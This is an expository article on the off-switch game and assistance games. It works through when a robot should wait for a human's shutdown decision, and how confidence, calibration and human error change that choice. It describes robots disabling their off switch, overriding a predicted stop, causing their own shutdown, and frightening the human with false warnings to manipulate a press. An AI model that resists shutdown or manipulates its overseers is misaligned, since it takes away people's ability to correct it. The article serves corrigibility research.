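# Acting on a predicted shutdown command in assistance games

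## The off-switch game and why an uncertain robot waits

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a human without fully knowing what she wants. Both receive the human's payoff, but only she knows what earns it. The off-switch game is the smallest such model. Its robot is considering one action and can take it immediately, wait for the human to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. A robot that is unsure of her preferences benefits from waiting because it can learn about them from her decision.

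A robot that can confidently predict the human's decision has less to learn from it. It may stop before any command arrives, or carry on and ignore the command when it comes. Judging when either choice makes sense requires knowing what the robot gains by waiting, which the off-switch game quantifies.

### The shutdown problem

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. This is true even if the agent has no instinct of self-preservation. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

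Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this worry into a design problem. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and they ask at least four things of it. It must tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. Thornley uses a narrower notion, "shutdownable", which covers only whether the agent shuts down when people want it to.

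Designers can reward the agent for obeying the button by using one reward scheme while the button is untouched and another once somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will give up some reward to prevent the press if the reward for shutdown is too small, and to cause the press if it is too large. In the second case, it might even do deliberate harm so that its programmers press the button. Making the rewards equal removes these incentives in their simple example, but it leaves the agent merely indifferent to the button. Thornley later proved that the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise expected utility to a wider class.

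An assistance game gives the robot a reason to want the human's decision, rather than changing the reward for shutdown. Soares and colleagues had already considered making an agent uncertain about its goal, and doubted that this would work. They imagined an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by voicing their displeasure. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them. It is uncertain only about what satisfies people, and maximising their satisfaction is itself the wrong goal. A similar problem arises in assistance games whenever the robot's model of the human is wrong.

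### A shared payoff that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistance game the form that later work builds on. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward a person is pursuing from her behaviour. If a robot watches people get their morning coffee and simply adopts the reward it infers, it will try to get coffee for itself. The cooperative version fixes the robot's objective as maximising the human's reward, and the robot has to learn what that reward is.

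The game consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the world changes after both act, and a reward function with a parameter θ that encodes what the human cares about. A probability distribution known to both players generates the starting state and θ, but only the human sees θ. At every step both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, and a discount factor sets how much later rewards count. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember anything else from the past.

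Because the payoff is shared, the human benefits from teaching the robot, although no rule requires her to. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. Suppose the robot starts out considering every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and assumes she works as if nobody were watching. If she makes two paperclips, it concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at the average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign of nearly even tastes, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 in the first round but gains 3.2 in the second.

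*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two sources. One is a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues called "hidden-goal MDPs" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of decisions taken step by step). The other is the 2016 paper, whose title gave the abbreviation CIRL. Recent papers, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), use the name "assistance games" for the same structure.

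### Three moves and a verdict

The researchers behind CIRL then cut the framework down to a single decision. In the game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is an override. It can announce the action and wait for her response. Or it can switch itself off without a command, which is a self-halt. If it waits, she either stops it or lets it go ahead as announced. Write U for the value of the action to the human, and set the value of shutdown at 0. Both players then receive the following payoff:

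| Robot's move | Human would stop it | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Self-halt | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice matters only in the first row. She knows U, while the robot knows only a probability distribution over its possible values. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models this with a third player, Nature, which moves first by choosing a value of U that only the human sees. U reflects everything that makes the action good or bad for her, including facts about the world as well as her tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew her utility function exactly might lack information she has, and so choose an action she knows to be disastrous.

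Suppose the action is worth −10 to the human with probability q and +10 otherwise, shutdown is still worth 0, and we start with q = 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and halting is worth 0. The value of waiting depends on how the human decides. Suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. She then allows the action when it is worth +10 and blocks it when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

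### The incentive to wait

The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of the other two moves. Here it is 6 − 2 = 4. In general, let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. Then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for the robot's expectation. Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the same result as subtracting each in turn and keeping the smaller difference, so

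Δ = min{ E[−U · (1 − π(U))], E[U · π(U)] }.

The first term compares waiting with acting at once, and the second compares it with halting.

Both terms simplify when the human is rational, because she stops exactly the actions with negative U. The first term becomes the chance that the action is bad times the average harm when it is, which is the harm her veto prevents. The second becomes the chance that the action is good times the average benefit when it is, which is the benefit the robot would forgo by halting itself. Neither term can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. This is the first half of Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game*, which states that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or halting. The second half is that waiting is strictly best if the robot gives some weight to both positive and negative values of U, because both terms are then above zero.

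In the running example the prevented harm is 10q and the benefit 10(1 − q), and Δ is the smaller of the two:

| q | Act at once | Self-halt | Wait | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | −8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot's best alternative to waiting is to act when q is below 0.5 and to switch itself off when q is above 0.5. At q = 0.9, the robot expects the human to stop it nine times in ten. Waiting is still better than switching itself off, because one time in ten she will let it take an action worth 10.

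The argument also holds when there are more than two possible values. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's in which Rob, a robot assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel and Alice decides, she accepts with probability 0.6, and an accepted booking is worth 30 on average, so the proposal is worth 18. Neth then shifts the range to −10 to 90, which makes Rob 90 per cent sure Alice would want the room. Booking is now worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. Rob still has a reason to ask, but Δ has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a bell-shaped belief about U. Δ rises as the belief spreads out and falls as its average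 moves away from zero in either direction.

Even a small positive Δ is enough to make the robot wait, because in the model an approved action yields the same payoff as an immediate one. If waiting reduced the payoff, through delay or by bothering the human, the robot would wait only if the loss were at most Δ, which in the running example is 4 at q = 0.4 but only 1 at q = 0.1 or q = 0.9. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues list the absence of such losses among the game's assumptions, along with an exactly shared payoff and common knowledge of the rules. They challenge another assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows, and show that when the robot has information of its own, the best joint plan can include cases in which it acts without waiting, even though the human is perfectly rational.

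### Her verdict as information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which philosophers usually credit to the statistician I. J. Good. If a decision maker can learn something for free before choosing, the expected value of choosing afterwards is at least as great as that of choosing now. Good published his proof in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

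In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents the proof as a comparison between two orders of operations. Someone who chooses now adds up each option's probability-weighted value over all the possible findings, then takes the best total. Someone who learns first takes the best option under each finding, then adds up those values. The second result is never lower. In the running example, the possible findings are "she allows it" and "she stops it". Acting contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6 under the first and 0.4 × (−10) = −4 under the second, while halting contributes 0 under both. Adding first gives 2 for acting and 0 for halting, so the best total is 2. Choosing first gives 6 when she allows the action and 0 when she stops it, for a total of 6, which is higher by Δ = 4.

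Skyrms also states that learning gains nothing when every finding would lead to the same choice, or when the decision maker is already certain what the finding will be. A robot that could predict a human's command with certainty would meet the second condition, so it would gain nothing by waiting to learn the command.

Good's theorem requires that gathering information not change what is being investigated. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, charged with keeping a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is dry. Neth observes that Rob's proposal in the hotel case might change what Alice wants. The theorem also requires the decision maker to be sure that it will update its beliefs correctly and then pick the best option. Neth doubts that any real machine could be sure of this.

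Waiting also differs slightly from learning, because Good's decision maker still chooses after hearing the result, whereas the waiting robot lets the human's decision take effect. The difference does not matter with a rational human, because a robot that heard "stop" and understood what it meant would switch itself off anyway. Neth points out that it does matter when the signal can mislead, for example when a noisy channel turns the human's "yes" into a "no". A robot might then value hearing the answer but still have reason not to be bound by it.

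### A press as random as lightning

The argument for waiting depends on the human's decision being connected to the action's value, U. To show this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace that decision with a chance event whose probability does not depend on U. If r is the probability that the action goes through, waiting is worth r × E[U]. This always lies between the value of acting, E[U], and the value of halting, 0, so waiting can match the better of those two options but cannot beat it.

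In the running example at q = 0.4, a rational human presses the switch four times in ten. If lightning trips it equally often instead, the stops fall on good and bad actions alike. The value of waiting then falls from 6 to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 from acting at once, and Δ drops from 4 to −0.8, so the robot does better to disable the switch. At q = 0.7, with lightning striking seven times in ten, waiting is worth 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2, and the robot does better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more generally that a robot that does not treat a press as evidence that it has misjudged the action's value will probably have a reason either to protect itself or to shut itself down.

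This is also why the model has to treat the human as someone who chooses, not as another source of interruptions. Real people fall somewhere between the perfectly rational human and the lightning, and the robot has less reason to wait the more often they err.

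## What it means to predict a stop

A robot that is confident of a stop may be confident of any of three claims:

- The human will press the switch.
- She would press it if she were present and informed.
- Stopping is better for her, so the stop is warranted.

The rational human in the off-switch game is present to decide and knows U, so these claims are either all true or all false. If she can be absent, ignorant of U or mistaken, a robot can be right about one claim and wrong about another.

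None of the claims is a command. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) treats a message as an instruction only if it comes from someone with authority over the agent, tells the agent to act, and calls for action now. Any other message is evidence for the agent to weigh. A rule the human adopted earlier authorises behaviour but does not command it. A received stop can meet all three conditions, but a predicted stop cannot because nobody has issued it.

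### Where the claims come apart

Suppose a cleaning robot starts leaking while its owner is asleep upstairs. She won't press the off switch, but she would if she woke and saw the floor, and stopping is better for her. A robot that stops only when it predicts that she will actually press the switch would keep flooding the kitchen.

To stop here without a command, the robot has to act on a prediction of what she would do. A proposal called *human in the counterfactual loop* bases a whole system of oversight on such predictions. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001 per cent of the time, and it consults a human only on heads. Either way, it predicts what she would say if consulted and acts as though she had said it. The rare real consultations give the predictor actual answers to predict. She can also answer long after the decision, so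 the prediction may concern a more careful judgement than she could make at the time. The system still errs whenever it mispredicts her. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* tentatively suggests a standing order, which would also cover the leak, to shut down when told to and maybe also when the person in charge is missing or would probably want a shutdown.

An owner who is awake may press the off switch only because she lacks a fact. For example, she may see her robot throwing away food that looks good and not know that the shop recalled it that morning. The robot can correctly predict that she will press the switch, but she would not press it if she knew about the recall, and stopping the robot is not better for her.

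The File Deletion Game of Garber and colleagues has the same structure. A human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. It can run the code, ask her, or decline to run it. If it always asks, her best response is to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, whichever code it has. An assistant with the version 1.0 code therefore knows that she would stop it only on the version where its code works. She would answer differently if she knew which code it had, but the game gives the assistant no way to tell her.

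More information does not always make a person's choice a better guide to her interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch. The car might predict with great confidence that she will press it, but the press would not be evidence about how well the car was driving. If something were wrong, she would struggle to understand it or respond to it. Explaining the facts to her would not help, because she lacks the capacity to reason about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

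The robot may also influence the order it is predicting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an assistance game in which the human sends a shutdown command along with her preferences, and the robot can block its own shutdown or cause it. A robot could also manipulate the human instead of the switch. If it frightens her with a false warning, it can correctly predict that she will press the switch because it caused her to do so. If the warning would make her press it whether the action was good or bad, her press is as uninformative about U as the lightning.

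*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Patrick Maher. You are 90 per cent certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he is eloquent enough to make you completely certain that he does. His eloquence gives you no reason to be completely certain now. Likewise, a robot that can talk its owner into a verdict has no reason to treat the verdict it expects as a sign of what is good for her.

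### From a belief to a predicted press

To predict a press, the robot combines a belief about the action's value with a model of how the human decides. If π(U) is again the probability that she allows an action of value U, the predicted chance of a press is

P(press) = E[1 − π(U)].

Return to the action that is worth −10 with probability q and +10 otherwise, and let q be 0.99. Suppose the human now errs 5 per cent of the time, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. One error rate is enough because the stakes are the same both ways; a noisily rational human, who errs more often when little is at stake, would need a rate for each value of U. The robot expects a press with probability

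0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941.

The robot's predicted chance of a press is lower than its confidence that the action is bad. The human misses 5 per cent of bad actions, so the prediction cannot exceed 0.95, even if the robot is certain that stopping is better for her.

Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. If a toddler pressed 94.1 per cent of the time regardless of the driving, the forecast would be 94.1 per cent at any value of q. Her press would leave q unchanged, whereas a press from the human with the 5 per cent error rate would raise it.

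Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a correction as a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. When the robot expects the action to be good, a correction is a press of the off switch. At q = 0.99, the robot's best guess is to halt, so a correction would be permission to continue. The robot assigns that permission a probability of 0.059.

### What each verdict would teach the robot

The human is 19 times as likely to press when the action is bad as when it is good (0.95 against 0.05). By Bayes' rule, a press multiplies the robot's odds that the action is bad by 19, and permission divides them by 19. At q = 0.99, the odds start at 99 to 1. A press raises them to 1,881 to 1, a probability of about 0.9995, and permission lowers them to about 5.2 to 1, a probability of about 0.84.

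| Belief that the action is bad | Predicted chance of a press | Belief after a press | Belief after permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.994 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.9995 | 0.84 |

Weighting the two possible beliefs in the last row by their chances gives 0.941 × 0.9995 + 0.059 × 0.84, which is still 0.99 after rounding. A likely small rise (from 0.99 to 0.9995) balances an unlikely large fall (to 0.84). The average must stay the same because the probability that the action is bad is the probability that it is bad and she presses, plus the probability that it is bad and she does not. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses this reasoning to derive the general rule that the average of the beliefs one might hold after seeing the evidence must equal the belief one holds now.

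Predicting a press gives the robot no new evidence that the action is bad, because the prediction comes from information the robot already had: q, its probability that the action is bad, and its model of the human. A robot that treated its prediction as an actual press would count the same evidence twice. Starting from q = 0.6, it would expect a press with probability 0.59, count this as a press and raise q to about 0.97. Repeating this would raise q above 0.99, although the human had done nothing.

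A robot has good reason to change its prediction when it sees something new. If the owner frowns and walks towards the switch, the robot should think a press is more likely, and it may also become more confident that the action is bad. The evidence for both changes is her frown and her walk, not the robot's forecast.

According to Briggs, the rule that present belief must match expected future belief applies only to someone who is certain that she will update correctly on true evidence. A robot that expects a faulty microphone to turn every noise into "stop" can foresee that its belief will rise, but it should not raise that belief in advance.

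### Discounting "carry on" as well as "stop"

At q = 0.99, permission lowers the robot's belief that the action is bad a good deal, to 0.84, but acting is still worth about −6.8 on average, while halting is worth 0. A robot free to follow its own estimate would therefore halt even after being told to carry on. In the off-switch game, a robot that waits gives up this freedom, and whether it should wait depends on how the payoffs compare.

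The same thing happens in reverse at q = 0.01. A press raises the belief that the action is bad to only 0.16, and acting is still worth about 6.8, so the robot would override the "stop" and carry on. With this error rate, permission can change the robot's choice only if q is below 0.95, and a press can change it only if q is above 0.05. Outside that range, the robot is more confident in its own view than in her accuracy.

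The robot halts after either answer, but permission still counts as evidence against its view. A second permission, if the human's errors were independent, would lower the belief from 0.84 to about 0.22, and the robot would then carry on. Its reasoning therefore differs from that of the witch trials, which *Conservation of Expected Evidence* recalls from a 1631 critique by the priest Friedrich Spee. In those trials, a good life proved the accused guilty just as a bad one did, since witches were said to pretend to be virtuous.

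Silence is much weaker evidence than permission. In the leak example, if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the owner is awake to respond, her silence lowers the robot's q only from 0.99 to about 0.989.

### Confidence and calibration

All these calculations take the 0.99 at face value. A forecast is confident if it lies close to 0 or 1. Whether such forecasts deserve trust depends on how often they come true. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the events to which he gives a 30 per cent chance occur in the long run. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) writes the condition as

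E[y | p = v] = v,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Among all the occasions on which a calibrated robot gives a press a chance of 0.941, the human presses on 94.1 per cent.

A predictor can be calibrated without being confident or accurate. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that always answers 0.5 about something that happens half the time. It is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the cases where the event happens from those where it doesn't. Another predictor may distinguish them well and still give the wrong probabilities. Two calibrated predictors can also give different probabilities for the same event, because they may group cases differently.

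High confidence does not imply calibration either. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) notes that many modern models, especially deep neural networks, tend to be miscalibrated. One diagnostic is the calibration slope, which compares the spread of the forecasts with the spread of the true probabilities, usually in log-odds. A slope of one means the spreads match, and a slope below one suggests overconfidence.

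Suppose the robot's belief that the action is bad has a slope of 0.5 and no other bias. When it reports 0.99, the action is bad about 91 per cent of the time. After permission, the robot puts the probability that the action is bad at 84 per cent, but the true figure is about 34 per cent. The robot would therefore halt because it expects acting to lose 6.8, when acting is actually worth about 3.1 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an agent overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise makes calibrated uncertainty a condition of the off-switch result.

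The robot cannot tell from its own beliefs whether its forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that they come true as often as it predicts. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, a forecaster whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates by them, expects to be well calibrated. An overconfident robot can therefore expect the same of itself, so someone has to compare its forecasts with what happens.

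That comparison is easiest for the claim that she will press, provided that the robot waits and lets her choose. If it halts itself first, she has no reason to press, and the forecast goes untested. Random consultations can test the claim that she would press if asked, but slowly. At a rate of 0.001 per cent, a hundred consultations take about ten million decisions. The claim that stopping is better for her is harder to check. Her answers are only imperfect evidence of it, so the car could predict every press the toddler makes without being able to determine when it should stop.

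## When confidence removes the reason to wait

Even a perfectly calibrated robot has almost no reason to wait for the human's verdict if it is sure enough of an action's value, because the verdict would add little to what it already believes. The incentive to wait, Δ, shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, at a rate that depends on the shape of its belief and how often the human errs.

### A narrowing belief

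Start with a rational human and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the robot waits, it receives U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of that is

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. To get Δ, subtract max{μ, 0}, the value of the better of acting and halting. If μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and the first term is already −|μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ). If μ is positive, subtracting μ turns the first term into −μ(1 − Φ(μ/σ)), which equals −μΦ(−μ/σ). Either way,

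Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Here is what happens when |μ| stays at 10 and the belief narrows:

| σ | Chance that the robot's best guess is wrong | Average loss when it is wrong | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.159 | 5.25 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 1.87 | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.00003 | 0.56 | 0.00002 |

Δ is the product of the two middle columns, and both fall as σ shrinks. A robot with a narrow belief is rarely wrong about whether the action is good, and when it is wrong, the true value tends to be close to zero, so little is lost. Halving σ twice therefore cuts Δ by a factor of more than 40,000. In the running example, where the action is worth either −10 or +10, a mistake always loses 10. A robot as sure as the one in the last row would have a Δ of about 0.0003 in that example, roughly 18 times the Δ in the table.

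By Theorem 1, even the robot in the last row does best to wait, but an incentive of 0.00002 is easily outweighed.

### A robot with no doubt left

Now let σ shrink to zero, so that the robot is certain of a single value U. The averages drop out of the definition of Δ, which becomes

Δ = π(U)·U − max{U, 0},

where π(U) is again the probability that the human allows the action. This gives two cases:

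- If U is 0 or more, Δ = −U(1 − π(U)), the benefit lost when she stops a good action.
- If U is negative, Δ = U·π(U), the harm done when she allows a bad one.

Neither expression can be above zero. Unless U is exactly 0, Δ equals zero only if she is sure to decide correctly. This is Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: for a robot that is certain of U, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. (Their paper prints the two cases with the conditions on U swapped. As printed, Δ could never be negative, and waiting would be optimal whatever the human did, which contradicts the corollary.)

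Waiting is optimal in a weaker sense here than it was for an uncertain robot. When Δ is zero, waiting is exactly as good as the robot's own choice, as a footnote in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out. The robot therefore has no reason to seek or avoid the human's verdict. Even a small chance of human error can break this tie. Suppose the robot is certain that an action is worth 10 and expects the human to stop it by mistake once in a hundred times. Δ is then −0.1, so the robot does better to bypass her.

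The corollary assumes a rational human, but the calculation uses only her decision about this one action. A robot that is certain of the action's value and knows she will decide correctly about it would still be indifferent, even if she judged every other action badly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find the result surprising. A robot with precise knowledge of U knows what it is supposed to do, so if it thinks the human might choose badly, it should take steps to prevent that. Garber and colleagues find something similar when the two players hold different information about the world. Their assistant can always defer to a rational human who is fully informed, but if the assistant is itself fully informed, it never needs to defer. The argument holds if the robot really does know U, but a robot that is certain and wrong would make the same calculation.

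### When the human errs

Most robots will have some doubt, and most humans make some mistakes. Return to the running example, where q is the chance that the action is bad, and let the human decide wrongly with probability ε in either case. If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it anyway:

10(1 − q)(1 − ε) − 10qε = 10(1 − q − ε).

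Acting at once is worth 10(1 − 2q), so waiting beats acting when ε is below q. Halting is worth 0, so waiting beats halting when ε is below 1 − q. The robot waits only while both hold, and

Δ = 10(min{q, 1 − q} − ε).

Put another way, the robot waits only while the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Error rate ε | Robot acts at once | Robot waits | Robot halts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
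| 0 | never | q between 0 and 1 | never |
| 0.05 | q below 0.05 | q between 0.05 and 0.95 | q above 0.95 |
| 0.2 | q below 0.2 | q between 0.2 and 0.8 | q above 0.8 |
| 0.5 | q below 0.5 | never | q above 0.5 |

In the last row the human might as well toss a coin, and her press is as uninformative as the lightning.

The same thresholds imply that the less reliable the human is, the less confidently the robot must predict a stop command before it halts without waiting for the command. At ε = 0.05, the robot switches itself off once q passes 0.95, where the predicted probability of a press is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. At ε = 0.2, the predicted probability at the threshold is only 0.68.

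Wängberg and colleagues extend this calculation to other beliefs and other patterns of error. Game theory assumes rational players. To describe a human who errs without giving up that assumption, they let Nature, which already chooses U in their model, choose the human's goal as well. With some probability she tries to maximise her utility, and otherwise she tries to minimise it. Since she has only two options, minimising utility is the same as choosing the wrong one. The action may be good or bad, so there are four possible situations, and the robot does not know which one it is in. In two of them the human and the robot want the same outcome, and in the other two they are opponents in a zero-sum game.

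What it should do then depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average benefit if it is, the average harm if it is not, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

P(good) × P(she is right, if good) × benefit − P(bad) × P(she is wrong, if bad) × harm.

(The last term of the printed theorem mistakenly uses her chance of being right, but the proof has the correct version.) With equal error rates and stakes of 10, this again equals 10(1 − q − ε).

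Halting can be better than waiting only if the human sometimes permits a bad action. Suppose she never does, but stops half of the good ones. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of harm would still wait for her, because waiting is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05 and halting is worth nothing. Similarly, acting at once can be better than waiting only if the human sometimes stops a good action. If she never does, but misses half of the bad ones, a robot that is 99 per cent sure of benefit gets 9.85 by waiting and 9.8 by acting at once.

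Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any belief and any kind of irrationality, but it also requires that, among good actions and among bad ones, the human's chance of erring does not depend on how much is at stake. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and the human wrongly stops one in ten of the small ones and none of the large ones. Her average error rate is 5 per cent and the average benefit is 10, so the formula puts the loss from her mistakes at 0.5 per good action. The true loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. For people who are more careful when more is at stake, a calculation from the five numbers understates the value of waiting.

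### Errors that depend on the stakes

Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handles such people, provided that the robot's belief is normal. It uses π′(U), the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises as its value rises, and the idea of a correction, which is a verdict that goes against the robot's best guess:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

The proof uses an identity for normal distributions, E[U·π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], whose left side is the value of waiting. Subtracting max{μ, 0} from μE[π(U)] leaves −|μ| times the chance of a correction, which is a press if μ is positive and permission if μ is negative.

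The second term, |μ| × P(correction), would be the expected loss from waiting if corrections came at random, since each one would replace the robot's best guess with an option worse by |μ| on average. The first term is the expected gain from corrections not being random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, σ², and with how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value. If her decision does not respond, or responds the wrong way, the robot never gains by waiting.

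Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the theorem to a noisily rational human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. Take β = 3.4, which makes her wrong about 5 per cent of the time when 10 is at stake, 19 per cent when 5 is at stake and 0.3 per cent when 20 is at stake. With |μ| = 10, the terms come out as follows:

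| σ | σ²E[π′(U)] | Cost of random corrections | Δ | Δ with a rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.36 | 1.96 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.99 | −0.45 | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.62 | −0.52 | 0.00002 |

With this kind of human, the robot waits exactly when σ² is greater than 2β|μ|. When μ is negative, multiplying the normal density by π(U) gives a function that is symmetric around zero, times an exponential in U with coefficient 1/(2β) − |μ|/σ². The average of U·π(U) is positive exactly when that coefficient is positive, and the same condition follows by symmetry when μ is positive. With β = 3.4 and |μ| = 10, σ has to be above 8.2, so the robot stops waiting once it is about 89 per cent sure that its best guess is right. In the two-value example, a human with a 5 per cent error rate kept the robot waiting until it was 95 per cent sure. The threshold is lower here because a normal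 belief puts most of the robot's possible mistakes near U = 0, where this human is least reliable.

For the noisily rational human, E[π′(U)] equals E[π(U)(1 − π(U))] / β. The product π(1 − π) is small when she is nearly certain to decide one way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot has less incentive to wait when the human is completely predictable and will almost always switch it off.

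That remark needs qualifying, because a rational human is also predictable to anyone who knows U, yet she gives the robot the strongest incentive to wait. (As β approaches zero, dividing by β offsets the shrinking product.) The incentive weakens when the robot can predict her decision from what it already believes, either because it is nearly sure of U or because she would press whatever U was. If she always presses, π′ is zero and Δ is minus the expected loss from random corrections. A robot that expects harm then has a Δ of zero, since waiting for a certain stop is the same as halting now. One that expects a benefit of 10 has a Δ of −10, because waiting would forfeit all of it.

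### Two exits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for several values of the mean μ. Where Δ is negative, they find that the robot, instead of waiting, switches itself off if μ is negative and acts directly if μ is positive. The self-driving car with the toddler on board is an example of the second case.

Two robots that predict a press with the same probability can respond differently. Both robots in the earlier examples expected a press with probability 0.941, and the stakes are 10 either way for each. The first was 99 per cent sure that its action was bad and faced a human with a 5 per cent error rate. Waiting is worth −0.4 to that robot, so it halts itself. The second was a car carrying a toddler who presses 94.1 per cent of the time regardless of the driving. If the car is 99 per cent sure that driving on is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting about 0.58, so it drives on and ignores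 the press it expects.

A self-halt seems to contradict the bracketed claim in the off-switch paper's abstract that the robot has no incentive to switch itself off "in this setting". The claim holds for a rational human, since by Theorem 1 waiting for her is never worse than halting. The introduction makes a similar claim on the condition that the human is "not too irrational", which in the running example means ε < 1 − q. When ε is greater than 1 − q, the robot has an incentive to switch itself off, as the paper's plots show. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how sure the robot is of harm. A 5 per cent error rate is low enough for a robot that is 90 per cent sure, but not for one that is 99 per cent sure.

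Both exits are correct by the robot's own estimate of q. Whether they are correct in fact depends on whether that estimate is.

### A robot that learns from her choices

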